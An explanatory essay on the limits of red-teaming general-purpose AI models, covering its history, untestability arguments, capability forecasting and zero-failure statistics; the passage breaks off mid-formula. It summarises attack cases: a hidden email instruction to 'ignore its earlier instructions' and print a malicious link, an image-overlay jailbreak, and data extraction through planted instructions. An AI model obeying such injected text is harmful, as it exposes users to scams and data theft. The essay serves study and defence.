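# The limits of red-teaming general-purpose AI models

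## What red-teaming is and how it passed from the military and cybersecurity to AI

Red-teaming means attacking or probing a system as an adversary would, to find failures so that its owners can fix them. Armies did this to war plans, and security specialists to computer networks, long before AI developers took it up. Developers now rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe to release. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from their work at Microsoft. Suppose an assistant built on a language model summarises a user's emails. A tester playing a scammer sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and print a malicious link. If the link appears in the summary, the attack has worked, and the product team can fix the assistant before a real scammer tries it.

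Most of the debate over AI red-teaming concerns general-purpose models, which accept open-ended inputs and can do many tasks their developers did not specify. The same language model can help a novelist with a plot and summarize patient records for a hospital, though the hospital work carries far more risk.

A capability is something a model can do when prompted or equipped in some way, whether or not it does so by default. For example, larger models can often read base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits, while smaller ones often can't. This matters to an attacker because a model that can read base64 may also follow a harmful instruction written in it. Elicitation is getting a model to show a capability or behaviour it has. A model may fail a long sum when a tester asks for only the answer, but get it right when the prompt tells it to write out the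 steps.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training that makes it refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, or a filter that blocks the answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Microsoft's testers found a very simple one in a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers laid the malicious instructions over an image.

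Developers use "red-teaming" for work on three separate questions. The first is what a model can do, such as whether it could talk a stranger out of money. Microsoft's team tested this by connecting a language model to speech software and prompting it to run a scam. The second is whether the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. The third is how the model behaves when nobody is pushing it towards harm, such as what a chatbot tells a user in distress or whether an AI agent with a routine job takes a step that no one asked for.

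Tests of a model's capabilities, its safeguards and its unprompted behaviour are easy to confuse, but they require different conditions. To learn what a model can do, a tester would prefer a version without safeguards. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six exercises and found that expert testers sometimes receive such versions. A test of the safeguards needs the version that customers will get, and a test of unprompted behaviour needs conditions close to ordinary use. The result of one test doesn't settle the others. A refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and a jailbreak that produces a useless recipe shows that a safeguard is weak, not that the model has a dangerous capability.

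### War games and devil's advocates

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Feffer and colleagues date the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to as early as the 1960s.

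RAND's games were older than that. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the institute's war-gaming in the 1950s, describes two rival versions. One division tried and failed to turn human behaviour into values for game-theory tables. The Social Science Division responded with its own game, which spread to universities and the State Department.

In red-teaming, one group plays the opponent of another group's plan and makes the moves the opponent might make, so the planners can see which of their assumptions fail. They may still not change the plan. Between 1962 and 1967, US officials played the Sigma games, which explored how politics and diplomacy would affect military options in Vietnam. The games suggested that relying on strategic bombing would lead the United States into a damaging war that was hard to leave, but according to War on the Rocks, a defence publication,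 there is little evidence that they altered the main American decisions.

Intelligence services wanted red teams for a slightly different purpose, to counter groupthink. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements posed no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to argue against the prevailing view. The role of devil's advocate is much older, since the Catholic Church appointed one to develop objections to proposed saints.

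*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, uses "red team" for surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates, and boards that offer independent judgment. It lists an attack on a computer system as one of several settings in which a surrogate adversary might work. One of its examples outside computing is a missile-defence programme in which small groups of young officers and civilian engineers designed and often built devices to defeat the system. They had no special expertise in countermeasures and no classified information about the system. Some of the devices worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence.

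These activities all give an outsider licence to object. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* records Micah Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on the practice, saying at the book's launch that "you can't grade your own homework". But an independent team can still be ignored. Zenko's most painful case is the US Federal Aviation Administration's red team, which got past airport security almost at will in the 1990s and reported its findings up the chain of command, but saw very little change before the attacks of September 2001.

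### Network intrusion and penetration tests

Computing developed its own form of red-teaming as mainframes spread. A podcast by The CyberWire, a security news outlet, dates penetration testing to the 1960s and 1970s. Majumdar and colleagues write that the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who acted as attackers and reported the weaknesses they found. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for much the same work. After 2001, the exercises expanded beyond software to test physical security and whether staff could be deceived.

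Penetration testing and red-teaming overlap, but testers use them to learn different things. A University at Albany glossary (2019) defines penetration testing as authorised evaluators mimicking real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Red-teaming covers any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes under real-world conditions.

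For example, a penetration tester might examine a payroll server and list its vulnerabilities. A red team might try to steal the payroll data by whatever route a particular criminal would choose, perhaps a phone call to the help desk, while the defenders don't know that an exercise is under way. Some sources cited by Feffer and colleagues distinguish the two differently, with the red team mapping vulnerabilities from an attacker's viewpoint and the penetration tester actively trying to find them. By the Albany and NIST definitions, much of what AI developers call red-teaming looks more like a penetration test, since it examines only the model, not the surrounding product and organisation.

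### The first AI targets

Before chatbots, the AI systems that researchers attacked most were classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a set of categories. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the classifier get it wrong, often a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice. One way to make such an input is to compute from the model's internals which changes will push its output furthest towards the answer the attacker wants, but this usually requires full access to the model. Real attackers seem to manage with less access. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and others of 100 webpages that may have been built to evade a phishing detector. The attackers used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

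Attacks on image classifiers fitted the security model fairly well, because a picture of a stop sign has a correct label and a tester can see immediately when the classifier gives a different one. But the failures were hard to fix. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress on robustness.

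Microsoft officially set up its AI red team in 2018, building on red-teaming already under way at the company. At first the team looked mainly for traditional security vulnerabilities and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it. Application security was still its main concern in 2021.

Chatbots introduced a different kind of failure, the offensive reply. Early testing for it produced datasets such as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe answers. Developers can use such data to train a program that flags offensive replies automatically. Feffer and colleagues point out that the dataset covers only certain types of offensive reply, so a test that depends on it will tend to miss the others.

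Red-teaming of generative AI owes as much to content moderation as to hacking. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, lists three activities that the term now covers for generative AI: security testing, audits of algorithms for faults such as discrimination, and the identification of harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues recall that in November 2022 the term was still little known among AI researchers, except those from the military or cybersecurity. Developers also began using language models as the attackers that year.

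### What carries over from cybersecurity

Security testers had a bounded system to test, a stated goal, failures that anyone could recognise, and patches that closed the holes they found. Testers of language models lack some of these advantages and have others only in part.

Before a security exercise, the red team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the adversary to imitate and the systems that are off limits. A company's network may be enormous, but someone can in principle list its machines, accounts and doors. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list every request it might receive. Sinha and colleagues add that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways that people do not predict. Testers therefore can't list everything a model might do, even when rules of engagement limit what they will try.

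AI red-teaming differs less clearly from earlier red-teaming in its goals. A developer can set a precise goal for testing a language model, such as "get working instructions for this weapon". In practice, Feffer and colleagues found that broad aims, like uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Some testers with limited time then kept returning to whichever area gave harmful outputs most easily. Vague goals were also a problem for military red teams. Members of the Defense Science Board's task force remarked that they rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams. This looks like a problem with how red-teaming is practised, which better instructions could fix.

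Failures are often harder to recognise in an AI model than in airport security or a computer network. Zenko mentions an exercise in which US government testers got fake guns and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. There is little room for argument about whether each attempt succeeded, or whether a file was stolen. It is harder to judge a chatbot's advice to a depressed teenager, or a chemical recipe that might or might not work, so Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists, chemists or virologists for such cases. New capabilities add to the difficulty, because when a model becomes more persuasive than its predecessors, Microsoft's team may have to work out what the harm would look like before testing for it.

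The largest loss in red-teaming's move from cybersecurity to AI is probably the ability to patch the flaws it finds. Common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a program that fails to clean the data users type in, or a wrong setting for who may open a file. Once an engineer finds the mistake, a small change to the code is often enough to fix it. A language model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from training and researchers still have a limited understanding of its internals. Developers can train a model against known jailbreaks, but many of the best-known classes of attack have no known fix. Developers who release a model for anyone to download also cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

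Cybersecurity also has a few flaws of this kind, which Sinha and colleagues emphasize. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers patch known exploits, make attacks harder and put several layers of defence around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and to stop building products whose safety depends on a perfectly secure model.

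That advice is part of their larger claim that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming. Their main reason is that attackers will take the easiest route, whether the weakness lies in the AI model or in the ordinary software around it. A team that tests only the model therefore imitates them poorly. They also argue that extending existing security practice to AI should take less work than starting again. Security already has rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained tools, and it has adapted to new technologies before, including the internet and cloud services.

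A review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming found evidence of a gap between the two fields. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported stages that security teams treat as routine, such as agreeing terms before the exercise or scanning the system. Companies don't publish everything they do, so the gap may well be smaller in practice. Microsoft's team, for example, describes an attack on both a model and the application around it, most of which a test of the model alone would have missed. Its testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the application's internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

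Some evidence also supports coordinated disclosure. Researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Those who disagree hold that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI flaws, and they worry that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that AI systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities as other software, even if the systems themselves differ in kind, and that components which are safe separately can still combine into an unsafe whole. Their reply is persuasive for finished products and for testing whether safeguards hold, where there is an attacker to imitate.

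It is less persuasive for the other two questions. Finding out what a model can do need not involve an intruder. When a model acts against its developers' intentions, the software itself is the adversary, as the authors acknowledge, and the closest parallel in security is work on disloyal insiders.

Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI teams to learn from security, think the field lost something when it took red-teaming from the military. In their view, a team that attacks a finished model starts too late to ask whether anyone should have built it for its intended purpose. They want the red team to start when a project is still an idea, and to question managers and lawyers as well as engineers. This role is closer to the devil's advocate of 2003 than to the network intruder, and it doesn't require a patch because the team is challenging a decision that people can still change.

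## The argument that a general-purpose model cannot be fully tested

To test a model completely, a developer would need to know everything the model can do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that developers can forecast how well a new large model will do on average, but that some of its abilities may stay unknown until somebody happens to type an input that reveals them.

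The average here is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text across a large and varied collection. Loss falls smoothly as developers give a model more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training data and more computing power. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is:

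loss = E + A / p^a + B / d^b

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of data. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to cheap training runs. As p and d grow, the two fractions shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it. However, Lourie and colleagues could not estimate a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations for each size of small model. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

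A model's average performance can improve smoothly while its ability at a particular task changes suddenly. One example in *Predictability and Surprise* is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 family of language models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Addition is a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so the model can become competent at it while the overall loss hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season.

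Surprises can also come after training. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked. This seemingly single-purpose game gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

Later writers added points about safety standards and about what a failed test can prove. Put together, the case against complete testing looks like this:

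1. A general-purpose model accepts any input, so testers can only try a sample.
2. Nobody can predict a new model's particular abilities well enough to know which inputs to try.
3. Nobody has stated the conditions in which the model should work, so testers have no smaller set of inputs to cover instead.
4. When testers fail to find an ability, the model may still have it.

Conclusion: testing cannot show that a general-purpose model is free of dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour.

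Testers can try only a sample of a general-purpose model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible twenty-word prompts. But a huge number of inputs does not by itself make a system untestable. A calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers has about 10^20 possible inputs, but engineers know the rule that its circuit follows, so they can infer from a few checks how it will handle the rest.

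Testers of language models have no rule for inferring how a model will respond to untested prompts from its responses to tested ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why the usual methods of software assurance don't provide one. Formal verification, for example, assumes that engineers can work out what a system will do from its design. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A good answer to one prompt is therefore only weak evidence that the model will answer a differently worded prompt well.

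### Testing against a stated purpose

Khlaaf's main concern is that general-purpose models lack a statement of the conditions in which they should work. Engineers who build self-driving cars write one, called an operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in city streets or a storm, and testers use the operational design domain to identify which of these conditions to worry about. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

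Developers released general-purpose models to the public without an operational design domain. Khlaaf says this makes evaluating their risks "intractable", because the models have too many possible applications and each brings its own risks.

Her remedy is to write an operational design domain for each use of the model. It covers the application, the people involved, how data enters and leaves, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. Assessors check each category, and the interactions between categories, for hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and probability, choose measures to reduce it, and rate it again. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data represents some groups poorly. She rates that hazard as critical and probable.

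A hospital might want an assistant to read a nurse's notes on each new emergency patient and suggest one of five levels of urgency. The table compares what testers could list for this assistant and for a chatbot with no stated purpose.

| What testers try to list | Hospital triage assistant | Unrestricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Suggesting one of five urgency levels when a patient arrives | Whatever a user asks for |
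| People | Triage nurses, doctors and patients | Anyone with access, and anyone affected by what they do with the answers |
| Routes in and out | The notes form, the patient's record and a field on a screen | Text, images, files, web pages and any tools connected to it |
| Groups to compare | Patients by age, sex, race, language, disability and pregnancy | The same groups, but in every use and every country |
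| Assets | Patient records and the hospital's network | Whatever users paste in or connect |
| What counts as a failure | A level that experienced clinicians would call too high or too low | Different for each use, and often disputed |

The hospital's testers can plan their tests around 40 common complaints, six age groups and four languages, which make 960 combinations. They could try each combination several times and compare the results with clinicians' judgement. This wouldn't cover every way of describing chest pain, but the testers could say which combinations they had covered and which they had left out, and a regulator could challenge their choices. The chatbot's testers can also make a list, but they can't say what fraction of the chatbot's possible uses it covers.

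However, a general-purpose model keeps its other abilities when it is built into a narrower product, as AI Dungeon's players discovered. If the hospital builds its assistant on one, a written operational design domain won't stop anyone from using those abilities. An employee could ask for something unrelated, or a referral letter could contain hidden instructions. The hospital has to enforce the limits in software. If the program around the model accepts only a completed form and passes on only a number from one to five, the assistant can't give anyone a recipe for explosives, though it can still give a dangerous number.

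So general-purpose models lack a stated purpose because of how developers release them, and for many products the developers or their customers could state one. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task. She acknowledges one large gap in her method. To rate a hazard, assessors need to know how likely it is, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate how likely a machine-learning model is to fail.

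A model can be safe even if there is no standard for it to meet. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod that meets a safety standard and is used in a car. If the standard had never existed, the same rod would make the car just as safe, but fitting it would be much less wise. The lack of a standard affects what people are entitled to conclude about the rod, and the same seems true of models.

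### Predicting abilities before anyone tests for them

If developers could predict a new model's abilities, they could aim their tests at the dangerous ones and ignore most of the 10^80 prompts. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such predictions are possible.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a developer could train a series of harmless models and then a dangerous one with no warning.

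Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability x, its score on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will be x^5. As x rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. With only a few models on the graph, as *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out, this looks like an ability appearing suddenly. If the test gives credit for each correct digit, the score rises gradually instead. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results this way, though they allowed that some real jumps might exist.

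Other researchers then looked for jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, scored by the probability that models gave to the correct answer and by a measure of their prediction error. Both measures are continuous, so neither should create a false jump, yet performance began to improve only after the pre-training loss had dropped below a certain point. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that the choice of metric explains every jump, and lists tasks where jumps seem to remain, such as modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

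The scoring explanation is less reassuring for safety testers than it may sound, because many harmful acts are all-or-nothing. An attack program that could take over a computer may do no damage if one instruction is wrong. The smooth curve underneath gives a warning only if somebody was already measuring it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task, not only on the mathematics of the metric.

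More recent work has mostly asked how well people can forecast performance, whatever the shape of the curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a predictable trend on only 18 (39%). On others it got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, even though both used some of the same training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho relied on two existing collections of models and say that better techniques may overcome these difficulties.

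*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, so a developer who knows one model well may learn something about another with equal loss. This pattern doesn't show what will happen when the loss falls further, and it doesn't cover the training that companies do after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training often brings out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently.

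The best recent evidence that prediction is possible comes from Stanford, where van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn from models that score close to zero. They make a test easier by giving the model a hint, such as the opening part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In another version, a stronger model influences each word that the weaker one chooses. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get larger, even for models that fail the original test. The researchers then fit one formula to all the results:

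accuracy = the larger of F and L + (A − L) × S(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

C is the size of the model or, on a logarithmic scale, the computing power used to train it. H is the size of the hint, and S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. L and A set the bottom and top of the curve, and F is the floor for models that have not yet made any progress. More computing power and a larger hint both raise the same sum inside S, so a small model with a large hint can stand in for a large model with none. The researchers forecast a future model's score by putting its C into the formula and setting H to zero.

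The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the version with a stronger model and fitted the formula only to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, then predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times more. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the real score of 25.9%, while ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

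Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that such forecasts will help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities. This looks realistic for an ability that someone has already named and built a test for. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and there may be neither for the most worrying abilities. The main comparisons also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence about false alarms.

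The claim that nobody can predict particular abilities is therefore too strong. It is much more plausible for abilities that nobody has thought to measure, though Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggests that even these may be limited. He argues that a model that learns by predicting human writing needs only the abilities of the humans who wrote it, so he expects it to develop no abilities unknown to humankind. This would make the list of possible abilities finite, though still very long, and Nolfi accepts that a model could be better than any person at something on the list. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and so had no such human limit. His argument is weaker for language models that also learn by trial and error.

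### A demonstrated ability is only a lower bound

If a model finds a security flaw in a program, the tester learns that it can find similar flaws, but the tester learns much less if it fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo illustrates the problem. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model different scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that help a model work through a task. Without any retraining, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. As a measure of the danger, the original 5% was too low by a factor of twenty.

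Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited a model's best performance. A model might also have most of the skills that a dangerous task needs and learn the missing one from material in the prompt. Testing each skill separately would then make the model seem safer than it is.

The same difficulty affects safety plans that depend on early warnings. Some AI companies test for a milder ability that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and continue training if they don't find it. Barnett and Thiergart object that both abilities could emerge between one test and the next. They could even appear at the same time, for instance if better scaffolding unlocked both.

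The logic is convincing, since one success proves that an ability exists and no number of failures proves that it doesn't. But Barnett and Thiergart also say that a failure to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, and this depends on who was looking. Three failed prompts from a careless tester are very weak evidence, but months of failed attempts by a dozen specialists with the best available tools are at least some evidence that the ability is absent. The buffer-overflow case is also unusually dramatic, and Barnett and Thiergart describe gains on some other tests as steady rather than sudden.

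### Useful tests that don't cover everything

Most defenders of red-teaming would accept that nobody can test a model completely, but they deny that this matters much. Doctors don't examine every cell in a patient's body, and a screening test that misses some cancers can still save lives.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes a more precise version of this reply. General-purpose AI has no specification to verify it against, and full verification is no longer feasible, but it is often enough to have a reliable idea of where a system will fail. In the paper's example, six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%. One gets worse as roads become more winding, following a simple formula, while another fails in a pattern that is much harder to describe. The owner of the first car can keep it off mountain roads, but the owner of the second doesn't know which trips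 to avoid.

This suggests that red-teaming is useful for finding the kinds of cases in which a model is dangerous. The reply assumes that someone records the features that separate these cases from safe ones. It also assumes that nobody seeks out the dangerous cases, but an adversary who learns about one will deliberately exploit it.

Testers can also narrow the problem by writing a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, argues that red teams should work from realistic threat models. An attacker who uses a chatbot over the internet may lose the account after too many suspicious requests, so a test with unlimited attempts exaggerates the danger. But an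 attacker who has downloaded a model can retrain it, which is usually enough to break its safeguards, so a test that uses only clever prompts greatly understates the danger.

Testers with a threat model only need to find what the specified attackers could get the AI model to do, rather than everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse, as long as the testers are better than the attackers, but they think present evaluations don't meet that standard. Testers who have a version without safeguards, or who can train the model for the dangerous task, can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the intelligence service of a large country. Their advantage mostly disappears if the developer publishes the model or somebody steals it.

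Threat models help least when the worry is that a model might act on its own. Human attackers can only use abilities that humans know how to bring out. A model pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend would not have this limit, and might use abilities that no tester found.

A threat model can also miss real threats. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model, also trained on genetic data, that identifies a biological threat people have missed. Wang and colleagues seem to recognise the problem. They want red teams to work from a product's safety specification but also to look for harms outside it, because nobody can write a specification for threats that don't exist yet. This is sensible advice, but it brings back part of the open-ended search that the specification was supposed to replace.

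### Whether to test the model or the system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that much red-teaming examines the wrong thing. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due and that the details are attached. All the harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

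This objection is separate from the four premises. Even a tester who could read every answer a model will ever give couldn't sort the harmful emails from the harmless ones, because the text might be the same in both and the information that distinguishes them is elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as spam filters and lists of dangerous web addresses.

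They apply the claim mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents or bias. They also want the model itself to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They still consider red-teaming useful for finding out what attackers can newly do with the latest models, so that everyone else has time to prepare. They see no point in asking a red team whether a model can be misused, since it always can. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer has little to gain from discovering a misuse of its model that it can't prevent.

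Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

Wang and colleagues distinguish between a model, a product and a system. A model is the trained network, a product is an application built with it, and a system is that product together with its users, monitoring, the staff who run it and everything else around it. Letting a browser save a password is fine on a personal computer but dangerous on a public one, so a tester who sees only the model's decision to click "save" can't judge whether it was safe. A system also has more defences than the model alone. A company can watch for suspicious patterns over a long conversation,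 ban a user, or block a new jailbreak soon after it appears.

This is probably the right approach for a product like the triage assistant. The product's safety specification serves much the same purpose as Khlaaf's operational design domain, and testers can include the form, the screen and the nurse in their tests. The approach is less useful for a general chatbot, which Wang and colleagues admit can be nearly indistinguishable from the model underneath. A larger system also has more points to attack, including every web page an AI agent reads and every tool it uses.

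Testing the model separately is still useful, because the same model may end up in thousands of products that its developer will never see. If it can write working attack programs, every company that builds on it would want to know. When a developer lets anyone download a model, there is no single system to test.

### Questions that need measurement

The argument rules out the claim that a developer's tests have shown a general-purpose model to have no dangerous abilities. No amount of testing could justify that claim while the range of possible inputs is open-ended and testers have no rule that connects the cases they tried to the ones they didn't. A developer can still make narrower claims, for example that a team with certain skills and tools spent a certain amount of time on a stated task and failed.

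Judging how much such a claim is worth requires evidence. It depends on how often better elicitation gets a model to do something it failed to do in earlier tests, and on whether outside attackers are better at elicitation than the testers. It also depends on how likely a given number of tests is to miss a rare failure, which statisticians can calculate under certain assumptions, and on how often released models have surprised their developers. If the answers were favourable, a developer might reasonably release a model after incomplete testing, as people do with most other technologies.

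The attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, can be a misleading measure of a model's vulnerability. Wang and colleagues describe a red team that thinks of one brilliant jailbreak, succeeds with it and stops, which gives a rate of 100%. If the team also tries 99 bad ideas, the rate drops to 1%, although the model is as vulnerable as before.

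## What a test that finds no failure can prove

Suppose a developer sends a new model 520 harmful requests, the same number as in AdvBench, one of the most cited public test sets, and none produces a harmful output. The developer wants to know what this result implies about the model's harm rate, the probability that a request drawn from a stated set produces a harmful output.

Call the harm rate p. The model then has a probability of 1 − p of getting through one request without a failure. If the requests are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't make a failure on another more likely, these probabilities multiply. The chance of seeing no failure in n requests is:

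(1 − p)^n

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 0.999^520, or 59.4%, chance of passing the 520-prompt test. A model that fails once in 10,000 has a 94.9% chance. Even these harm rates matter once the public has the model. The last column of the table gives the number of prompts a developer would need to bring the chance of passing below 5% at each harm rate.

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Failures expected in a million such requests | Prompts needed |
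|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 100 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 10 | 299,572 |

In practice the developer knows the test result but not the harm rate, and so has to work backwards. The usual approach is to find the harm rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

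n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. For 520 prompts the exact calculation gives 0.57%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is no higher than that, or about one failure in 174 requests. A model right at that limit would still produce about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million requests.

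"95% confidence" means that a model with a harm rate above 0.57% would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the harm rate is below 0.57%. To get a probability for the harm rate itself, the developer needs a prior, a statement of how likely each harm rate seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting answers when the count is zero. For example, after 520 clean prompts, a prior that treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.10%. The expected number of failures in a million requests is about 1,900 with the first prior and 960 with the second.

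The paper recommends putting real information into the prior, which here might mean results from earlier models. It also cautions that an upper bound chosen to be safe can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. For instance, a developer who ranked risks by their upper bounds would put the least-tested risk first, even if there were good reasons to think it harmless.

### How many prompts a safety claim needs

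In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses this arithmetic to work out which safety claims a test that finds no failure can support. She thinks the right question is which claims a given benchmark is large enough to support, and that critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have gone too far.

Her method compares two possibilities. Either the model has an unacceptable harm rate, p, or it has an acceptable one, rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5, the acceptable model fails half as often as the unacceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is:

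Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

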